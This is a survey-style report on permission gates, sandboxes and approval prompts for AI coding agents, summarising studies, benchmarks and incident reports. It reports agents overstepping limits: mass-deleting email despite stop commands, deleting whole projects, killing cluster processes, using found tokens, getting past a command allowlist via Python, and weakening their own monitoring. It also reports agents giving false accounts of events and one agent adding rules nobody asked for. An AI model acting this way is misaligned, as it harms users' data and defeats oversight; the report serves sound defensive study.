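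*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a question is worth asking. The answer must be missing from the conversation, impossible to look up with a tool, necessary for the task, and something the user can supply. Asking customers whether they would accept a particular replacement passes the test, but asking them to confirm the only order they have does not. Asking about a missing file usually fails too, since the agent can search for it. Requests for permission are different because a gate may need the user's consent to a payment even if the answer is predictable.

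The assumption that users pay attention is the weakest of the four, given the catch rates in Anthropic's and Yan's experiments. Even users who look closely may misjudge what they find. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had eight people each check agents' work on five tasks. Participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of those, they noticed that something was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

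If the user is away, an agent that asks a question has to wait for the answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. If that person is available in a tenth of periods, an agent with the only open question waits ten periods on average. The wait does little harm if the agent has other work to do, so an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner. It can also keep searching for the answer while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds it.

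On 864 simulated sets of tasks, a policy that took all pending questions into account had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it accounts for the person being absent but not for the person being inattentive.

Interruptions burden people in several ways. Wang, Liu and Wang count the notification separately from the time it takes to answer, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a penalty for privacy. Zhang and colleagues give a larger penalty to questions that are hard to read or unnecessary. In their tests with eight models and simulated customers, a limit of one to three questions cut this penalty by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned without a limit.

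Agents can therefore do without many clarifying questions, but these results don't show that they can do without confirmation prompts. The limit didn't count confirmations that the customer-service rules required. Once an agent had used up its questions, it went ahead without an answer, which would be dangerous for a flagged deletion. A gate that limits its prompts has to block serious calls once it reaches the limit.

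### Which response to try first

A gate can use several responses in turn, starting with one that uses few resources and passing on only the cases it doesn't settle. Suppose a gate tries repair on all 118 flagged calls from the earlier example, of which 100 are good and 18 are bad, and each bad call would cost 1,000. Suppose also that repair settles 80 of the good calls and 12 of the bad ones, and that another bad call gets through in a new form. That leaves 25 flagged calls.

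| Sequence | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Block all 118 | 2,000 |
| Repair, then block the remaining 25 | 1,412 |
| Repair, then ask a user who catches 60% of bad calls | 3,049 |
| Ask that user about all 118 | 7,378 |

Repair followed by blocking works best here, but only by a small margin. If two bad calls got through the repair stage instead of one, blocking everything from the start would be better. Asking the user after repair would beat blocking only if the user caught about 93% of the remaining bad calls. People might read 25 prompts more carefully than 118, although the group in Yan's study that got fewer prompts caught no more overreach.

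The right order also depends on why the gate flagged the call, whether the call's effects are reversible and whether the user is available. The next table is a proposal based on the cost model and the evidence about each response. The experiments on repair used one fixed order, so they don't show which order is best.

| Reason for the flag | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path, name or argument | Repair, then block | The same |
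| Doubtful permission, reversible effect | Use a fallback and tell the user | Use a fallback and list it for review |
| Doubtful permission, irreversible effect | Ask, and block unless the user approves | Block, save the question and do other work |
| Instructions planted in a file or web page | Block, then repair from the user's request; halt if it happens again | The same |
| Action that the rules always forbid | Block | The same |

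Repair comes first only for factual mistakes, where software can check the correction.

After a prompt injection, the harness should remove the planted text before it asks the agent for a new call. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a system can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly reverse the agent's external actions. Asking the user to confirm the call is risky at this stage because the agent's description of it may come from the attacker.

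Reversibility matters because it lowers *L*. If a backup reduces the loss from 1,000 minutes to the 5 it takes to restore a file, running a flagged call costs 0.75 on average, which is less than a single prompt. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for an exact undo:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the user can restore that state without anyone else's help;
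- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A sent email fails the third condition, and even a file can be harder to restore than it seems. In one test, someone else edited the file after the agent did, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping changes still needed a decision.

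Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from read-only to irreversible, and their gate requires user confirmation for the three classes that are hardest to reverse. Sorting calls this way didn't reduce the number of prompts when they replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. The gate produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that required confirmation for every call that changed something. Automatic backups would have avoided only one prompt in those runs because so few calls were suitable. The classes are also hard to assign. When one of the authors reviewed 148 tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the pair's draft list.

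If mistakes are easy to undo, the user can check several steps at once. Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses when to pause an agent for the user to check its work, so that the whole task takes the least time. In a test with 48 people, these pauses cut the average time to 229 seconds, from 265 with a check only at the end. They saved about 29% when the agent's mistake came early, but tasks took 4.5% longer when it came late. The model accounts only for time, so it suits actions that are easy to undo, such as filling a shopping cart. For high-stakes actions, Zhou and colleagues suggest looking into mandatory checks, however accurate the agent is.

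A gate also needs a rule for questions that nobody answers. LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without acting. The equivalent for an irreversible call is to leave it blocked. An agent that will run overnight can avoid some of these blocks by asking the user, before they leave, to approve the irreversible steps it expects, such as deleting a list of remote branches.

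## The cost of gates in failed tasks, interruptions and delay

The comparison above used invented figures for the disruption caused by a blocked call and by a prompt. Benchmarks and usage data give some idea of the real disruption, although every common measure misses part of it.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | Legitimate tasks the agent finishes | Attacks that succeed along the way, and the price of each success |
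| False positive rate | Good calls the detector flags | How much work each wrong flag stops |
| Prompts per task | Questions put to the user | Bad calls that run without a question |
| Supervision time | Minutes spent on prompts, watching and checking results | Whether the user catches anything |
| Delay and tokens per call | Extra waiting and extra text for the models to process | Whether the agent finished or gave up early |

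Even task success can be hard to score. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) had agents build the database program SQLite under tight restrictions. The usual folder was read-only, so the agents built it in their own workspace. All 36 attempts failed the official check, which covered only the usual folder, but 80.6% passed when the researchers extended the check to the workspace. On another task, 13 runs passed by submitting the right number, although the restrictions had blocked access to the dataset the agents were supposed to count.

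A false positive rate is an average, and some kinds of work are wrongly flagged more often than others. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a model that checks agents' steps. In tests on recorded runs, 43.6% of the model's 307 false positives were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 25.7% were cases where the agent met something suspicious and handled it safely. An agent that works with passwords or payments all day will probably get more wrong denials than average.

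A system can prompt users less without being any safer. Yan's participants got fewer prompts under standing rules, but more overreach went ahead. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the old default. Removing prompts would by itself produce much of that increase, and the figure doesn't include the time people spend checking finished work. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, one agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning.

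Short delays per call can add up over a long task. TRIAD added 5.1 seconds per step with one agent, which would come to about 42 minutes over 500 steps. Token counts don't capture this delay. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a defence against malicious tool descriptions used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent but took 3.7 times as long. Auto mode's fast filter reduces both token use and delay by letting most calls skip the slower reasoning stage. In August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier's tokens, though they still have to wait for it.

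Tests that include attacks can make a gate look faster than it would be in ordinary use. Mou and colleagues found that agents took fewer steps when they received the gate's feedback, and they attribute this to unprotected agents wasting steps on the attacker's instructions. StateMirror's time savings are better evidence that a gate can speed up ordinary work, because they came from correcting the agent's own mistakes.

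### How false positives add up over a long task

At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, a task with 500 good calls that go through the classifier has an 87% chance of at least one wrong flag. The next table compares two kinds of gate, assuming that errors are independent. One ends the session, so the agent has to start again. The other denies the call, and the agent gets past the denial with a single retry, which Anthropic describes as the usual result of a false positive in auto mode.

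| Good calls the task needs | Chance of at least one false positive | Average calls if each one forces a restart | Average calls if each one costs a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 123 | 100.4 |
| 500 | 87% | 1,605 | 502 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 13,510 | 1,004 |

If *f* is the false positive rate and *n* is the number of good calls needed in a row, the restart column is ((1 − *f*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*f*. This grows exponentially with *n*, while the retry column grows only linearly.

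Results will be worse than the retry column shows if some denials leave the agent with no other way to finish the task. If one wrong denial in ten stops the task for good, the gate would cause 18% of 500-call tasks to fail, even though it never ends a session. Restarting can also be worse than the table shows, because a detector that wrongly flags a necessary call will probably flag it again on the next attempt.

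### Security settings on and off in six coding agents

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much different restrictions hinder agents. They ran the same model, GLM-5.2, in six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Each of the 23 tasks combined a legitimate job with planted material meant to make the agent do something harmful. The researchers ran each task ten times per setting, with a given security mechanism on or off where the harness allowed both. Separate automatic checks recorded how much of the job was done and which parts of the attack succeeded.

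The table gives the share of checks passed, averaged over the harnesses that could run both settings. In the first row, a second model answered the permission requests in place of a user.

| Mechanism | Job checks passed, off | Job checks passed, on | Attack checks passed, off | Attack checks passed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second model | 95.4% | 77.1% | 95.6% | 29.2% |
| No network access, or only to listed sites | 90.9% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.8% |
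| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 100% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% | 99.8% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| Limits on file locations | 81.6% | 81.9% | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Limits on outside tools | 73.3% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 54.2% |
| Filter for injected text (one harness) | 85.0% | 83.1% | 26.7% | 23.3% |

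The big losses came where the job needed the same capability as the attack. In one network task, installing the required packages from a registry also triggered code that sent data to an attacker. Cutting off the network stopped both the installation and the data transfer. Across the network tests, the agents passed 162 fewer job checks, and 161 of those involved a network connection. Passes on checks of the code itself fell only from 437 to 436 out of 480.

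Read-only mode was a poor tradeoff in these tests, since it prevented 367 job checks from passing but only nine attack checks. The loss of job passes also varied greatly between the two tasks. In Claude Code, the score on a takeaway-ordering task that required lasting changes fell from 82% to 20%, while the score on an audit of bicycle dispatch data fell only from 66% to 59%. Each run of the ordering task had ten checks, so 20% means an average of two passes per run, and such a result is hardly a fifth as useful as a complete one.

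When a mechanism did not stop the agent from completing the task, the agent usually had another way to do it. The list of forbidden commands even improved the scores, because in some runs the attack copied a signing key into the report the user had asked for, and blocking the copy kept the report valid.

But a mechanism can also avoid disrupting tasks because it doesn't stop anything. Claude Code's attack score was 97.5% with or without limits on file locations, while in Codex the limits cut it from 100% to zero. In one run with a list of allowed commands, Qwen Code's gate rejected a harmful program, but the agent then ran the same program through Python, which was on the list. That run passed every job check and every attack check.

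Gates affected some harnesses much more than others, which the averages don't show. Treating the project as untrusted lowered the average job score by 20 points, entirely because Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 of its runs. The other four harnesses kept perfect scores. Approval by a second model lowered Qwen Code's score by 45 points and did not lower Claude Code's, although both used the same agent model and reviewer. The difference probably lies in which calls each harness submits for approval and what message it returns to the agent after a refusal.

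In the same test, turning approvals on raised Claude Code's input tokens from 8.3 million to 22.5 million for about the same job score. Qwen Code's fell from 11 million to 4.1 million, but it passed only half of its job checks, so the drop doesn't show that approvals made it more efficient.

Most mechanisms were tested on only two to four tasks, so a different selection of tasks could change their ranking. Every task contained an attack, so the scores don't show how much a mechanism hinders work when there is no attack. A model answered the permission requests, so the test didn't measure time spent waiting for a person.

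### When the environment refuses

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models on ordinary work without planted attacks. Each model ran inside a coding agent and attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had full administrator rights. The second level removed those rights. The third also limited the network to a fixed list of 205 domain entries and made most system folders read-only.

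The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agent about them. When the agent tried a forbidden action, it got an ordinary error message such as "403" and could go on working. This resembles a form of deny-and-continue that gives the agent no reason for the denial.

The study counts a run as a success if the benchmark's own check passes. It records denied operations separately and does not score compliance, because the agents could not break the policy. An agent that tried a blocked website 80 times before finishing would score the same as one that never tried it. The study therefore measures how much the restrictions hinder agents, not how well they protect anything or how willingly agents accept them.

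All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strictest level. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, from 82.0% to 74.9%, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 73.4% to 55.1%, and its cost rose by 21%. The policy made seven tasks impossible, for example because they required the agent to install a program in a read-only folder. Excluding those tasks, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 percentage points.

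| Outcome on the 82 tasks that remained possible | Full rights | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Agents rarely gave up, and kept looking for a way around the restriction until they ran out of time or produced something wrong. When they succeeded at the strictest level, they used 26% more tokens than in successful runs of the same task with full rights. On one task, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate stayed at about 84% over 100 runs, but its median cost nearly tripled.

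As in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the restriction did more harm when it removed something the job needed. The benchmark's own sample solution still worked at the strictest level for 50 of the tasks, and the agents' success rate on those fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. For 32 others, Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new solution to show that the task was still possible. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.6 times as high. Before deployment, a gate's designer could similarly replay known good runs and count how many the gate would break.

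About 62% of network denials were for repeated attempts to reach a destination that the system had already refused in the same run. Giving a reason for the denial might have prevented some of these attempts, although installation software often retries by itself. In their customer-service tests, Sankar and colleagues recorded 72.7% task success with no gate. Success was lower with denials, whether or not they were explained, but only the drop with unexplained denials was statistically significant.

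### Pull requests and denials in everyday use

Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this or specify the comparison group.

As in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, users chose their own mode, and that alone could produce the gap. Suppose heavy users open ten pull requests a month and light users five, with or without auto mode. If 75% of adopters are heavy users, compared with 40% of everyone else, adopters will average 8.75 and the others 7, a 25% difference even though auto mode had no effect.

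The type of work matters too. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If others do the same, slow and delicate work ends up in the manual group. A count of pull requests also doesn't reflect their size, their quality or whether anyone merged them.

A fairer test would switch randomly chosen teams to auto mode first and compare them with teams that haven't switched yet. Auto mode could plausibly bring some gain, because the agent can keep working without waiting for an answer. Less waiting may account for most of that gain, since in the test by Zhu and colleagues, where a model answered the requests, Claude Code did equally well with and without approvals.

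One team at Gusto analyzed its own transcripts and found a denial in about 10% of sessions. False positives could account for all of these denials. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would contain a wrong denial if each session sent 26 good calls through the classifier. Kunsman, however, found the denials he got reasonable.

### When users switch the gate off

Users may bypass a gate that is too much trouble, and so lose its protection. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, where the agent runs calls without asking, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a prompt for a shell command. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules are of the broad kind that auto mode suspends, such as one that allows any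 Python script.

The 62% overstates how many people work without protection, because a single click months ago counts the same as daily use of bypass mode. Some of the bypassed sessions may run in a sandbox where the agent can do little damage. But Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts made its engineers more likely to bypass checks altogether.

A gate's protection depends on how many bad calls it catches and how often it is on. If bad calls are equally common in all sessions, a gate that catches 89% of them but is on in only 75% of sessions stops 67% overall. A stricter gate that caught 95% but was on in only 60% of sessions, because users switched it off in the rest, would stop 57%. A designer can therefore make users safer by removing needless prompts, even if the gate then misses slightly more bad calls.

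### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and instead interrupt the agent when they want to change its course. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use from late 2025 to early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

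Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires users to be able to intervene, but doesn't require them to approve every action.

The figures compare users at different stages, and those with 750 sessions are unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such users may have preferred to work this way from the start.

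More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention to safety. People most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or correct it, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the common reasons include no separate category for stopping a dangerous action.

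An interruption also works only if the user is watching and the agent stops when told. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. A deletion may finish before anyone sees it, and an agent may continue after being told to stop, as in Yan's inbox example.

Interrupting therefore suits actions that the user can undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's developer platform, a model judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Asking users to confirm only those calls would produce few prompts. But the reduction depends on how strictly the designer defines "irreversible". Waghmare and Sufi's gate used a broader definition and did not reduce the number of prompts.

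## Failures of gates in deployed agent systems

Bad calls also get through in everyday use for reasons other than late interruption. Many failures that users and companies have reported had little to do with the detector's accuracy.

| What broke | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gate examined the call | A rule covers the agent's file-reading tool but not its shell commands | A check on every route to the file |
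| Someone had turned the gate off | A user disables delete protection for one clean-up and leaves it off | Protection that switches back on after the task |
| The user approved a call without understanding it | The prompt names a script but not what the script does | A prompt that states the effect |
| The agent or the gate inferred a permission | "Clean up the PR" becomes permission for a force push | Explicit consent to the exact action |
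| The stop came too late | An agent goes on deleting email after the user objects | A check before the first deletion, and a stop control outside the model |

One incident can involve several of these. A user may turn a gate off because its prompts were unreadable, for example.

### 290 reports of damaged or leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and eleven other agents for the remaining 132. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

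Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it did any damage.

The researchers read 100 reports and defined a set of labels for the causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. A report could have more than one cause, so the counts overlap.

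| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** |
| Wrong action | 130 |
| Instruction not followed | 56 |
| Prompt injection | 21 |
| **Harness** | **218** |
| Safeguard that failed | 147 |
| Fixed policy that was too loose or too strict | 130 |
| **User review** | **105** |
| Automatic approval switched on | 80 |
| Uninformative prompt | 31 |

Some of the model's wrong actions were simple slips. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is shell shorthand for that directory. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but did more than the user asked. One user asked the agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

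In 77 reports, no gate covered the route the agent took. The harness had a policy for its built-in file tools, but it didn't apply to shell commands that did the same thing. Auto mode has a similar gap, since file edits inside the project skip its classifier. In another 52 reports, filters examined shell commands but checked their text, not their effect on files.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, so there was no review. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, because a session can otherwise involve hundreds of prompts. Overly strict protection can also lead users to turn it off. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

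Of the 31 reports of uninformative prompts, six also involved automatic approval. A prompt can obscure even a trivial edit. In the researchers' example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a shell script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards. The prompt included an option to stop asking about the editing command, which would have let the agent use that command on other files without confirmation.

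Among reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as normal in 68% and gave a false account of events in 11%. Of the reports that cover whether the user could recover, 40% describe a permanent loss.

### Staging changes so that users can undo them

The researchers responded by building YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It combines three mechanisms:

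- **Staging:** YoloFS holds every change in a separate area, and the real files stay as they were until the user commits the changes.
- **Snapshots:** after each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can go back to an earlier state and try again.
- **Access prompts:** nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks first. The prompt names the file, and the user's answer can become a rule that covers the file whatever command tries to open it.

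Staging is a fallback for every change, whether or not a detector has flagged it. Snapshots allow a kind of repair after the call has run, when its effects are easier to judge.

The first test used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but YoloFS had only staged the changes, so a user could still have rejected them.

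No user took part in the test, however, and someone who approves prompts without reading them might commit changes the same way. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot. In a separate speed test on the Linux kernel, the session ended with more than 100,000 files to commit, too many for anyone to review one by one.

The second test consisted of 112 routine file operations. With YoloFS, Claude Code completed 99% of them and the user had to act an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it. Codex, which relies on its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. An automated driver approved all the requests, so the test measures how many requests a user would get, not how well people would answer them.

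YoloFS protects only files, so it can't restore a branch that the agent has deleted from a shared server.

### How often harm occurs

The 290 reports can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions there were in total. Claude Code has 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot has 28, but Claude Code may have had more users in that period, or users who were more likely to post about problems.

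The same gap makes it hard to tell how much risk automatic approval adds. It was on in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. If that share held for all the agents in the study, automatic approval would be only slightly more common in the reports than in ordinary use. The comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 agents and some describe weaknesses that involve no session at all.

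Reports also favour damage that people notice, because users can't post about damage they don't know about. The user noticed at once in 83% of the reports that include this information. Security researchers supplied the cases in which the user remained unaware, typically thefts of passwords or keys. When a gate stops a bad deletion, there is usually no incident to report. So gates may work most of the time, even though the harness contributed to the incidents in three quarters of the reports.

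Cases that a company selects can have the opposite bias. Anthropic described three actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company. In one, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of GPUs during training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

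The other two were the administrative cloud role that Claude chose for read-only billing access and the attempted upload to a public code-sharing site.

Anthropic chose all three examples, and its gate succeeded in each. They are good evidence that an agent doing ordinary work can propose a very destructive call, but they don't show how often this happens or how many such calls auto mode has let through.

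The agent in the billing case also took a narrow request as grounds for much wider powers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an October report in which OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### The agent that was told to confirm before acting

The researcher in Yan's inbox example was Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she used the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort her email. In her account, which Willison reproduces, she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which condenses a long conversation, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

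The agent then began deleting old messages in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Krebs on Security (2026) also describes the ignored messages but relies on the same posts and screenshots, so the explanation that compaction removed the instruction is Yue's own.

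If she was right, the only safeguard against the delete command was her request in the conversation. A gate keeps its rules in the harness, where compaction can't remove them. A standing rule to ask before deleting email would have held the first deletion, even if the agent had lost her request. To avoid a prompt for every message, the gate could have shown her the full list and asked once.

Yue's attempts to stop the agent had the same weakness, because they were also messages to the model. A stop control in the harness would refuse the agent's next call without waiting for the model to respond. Yan warns that human intervention may come too late once an agent is running. Yue was watching and objected within minutes, but this was too late to save some of her email.

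The pilot on the small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because the conversation was too short to need compaction. A safeguard that depends on the conversation has to be tested in one long enough to trigger compaction.

Other agents have failed in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 56 reports that involve an unfollowed instruction. In 28 of them, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, and in 38, the agent ignored an instruction it still had. Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but they still can't follow an instruction that is missing from their input.

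### Written rules that the harness can't enforce

Many developers put their security rules in a text file such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code gives to the model along with its other instructions. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) studied 481 such public files to find out how many of the security rules Claude Code could enforce through its built-in controls, such as permission rules and the sandbox, without the developer writing code.

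Yan searched the files for words such as "must" and "never" and found 4,661 lines or sentences. A language model marked 870 of them as security rules and compared each with a table of the available controls. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strictly a match was defined.

The harness can easily enforce a rule against running "npm publish", which releases a software package to the public, because it can recognise the command. It has no matching control for "Never commit secrets or tokens", because Claude Code's permission rules can match a command or a file path but can't search a commit for a password.

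Some of the remaining rules could be enforced by gates that Yan didn't count, which either require code, such as a program that scans for secrets, or let a model decide. For example, auto mode's classifier reads the project's standing instructions, so it may block a call that breaks one of them. The percentages also cover only the rules the search found, about two thirds of the total according to a manual check, and the files came from GitHub's search results, not a random sample.

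The main problem for developers is that rules the harness enforces look the same as rules it leaves to the model. A developer who writes "never" gets no indication of which kind of rule it will be.

### A rules file and a gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare the two forms of control. Four coding agents worked on small programming tasks: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. All except Gemini CLI also faced four kinds of temptation:

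- a forbidden route to a service that had refused the agent's request;
- a destructive administrative shortcut;
- a planted instruction to send an access token to another address;
- a recommendation to install an invented software package.

Each agent worked with no rules file, a one-page rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts to measure the file's effect alone. For every temptation except the package, a gate could stand between the agent and a simulated service and block any request on a fixed list.

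The gate had to act in 5 of 90 runs, 3 of the 45 without the rules file and 2 of the 45 with it. All five involved OpenCode. In one, the agent kept trying after the first denial, and the gate blocked every attempt. The design guaranteed this perfect record, because Dhuri had put the forbidden requests on the list beforehand.

A mistake in the experiment's script removed the most important comparison. Dhuri had planned to test the agents both with and without the gate, but every run at these three boundaries with the rules file or no file used the gate. The study therefore can't show whether the rules file reduces the number of forbidden actions that succeed. Only the neutral file was tested without the gate. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, and the service refused them in 3 of the 7.

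Even with permission prompts off, agents often asked a person before taking the destructive shortcut. Nobody was there to answer, so these runs ended with a request for a decision. This happened in 11 of 15 runs without a file, 8 of 15 with the rules file and 9 of 15 with the neutral file, and differences this small could easily be chance. No agent destroyed any data in these runs, but an agent that asks on its own only about half to three quarters of the time cannot replace a harness that asks every time.

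The rules file may have changed the behaviour of one agent, OpenCode. Without the file, OpenCode used an access token in all five runs with the destructive shortcut. It had found the token in the project and had not been given it for the task. With the file, the gate blocked one attempt to use such a token, and none reached the service. Five runs in each condition are too few to be sure that the file caused the difference.

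The file also lowered Codex's pass rate on Dhuri's hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex had applied a rule about safely repeatable requests more widely than Dhuri intended, and added a requirement that the tasks did not mention. Dhuri accepts that this was a defensible reading of the file. A written rule can therefore disrupt work it was never meant to affect, and the effect can differ between agents.

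Dhuri concludes that the file worked as advice and that teams should enforce boundaries with a gate. This conclusion rests more on how the two controls work than on the counts, because none of the four boundary tests had enough runs to support a verdict. A gate like Dhuri's also requires someone to list the forbidden requests in advance. By Yan's count, most security rules that developers write have no built-in control that could enforce them.
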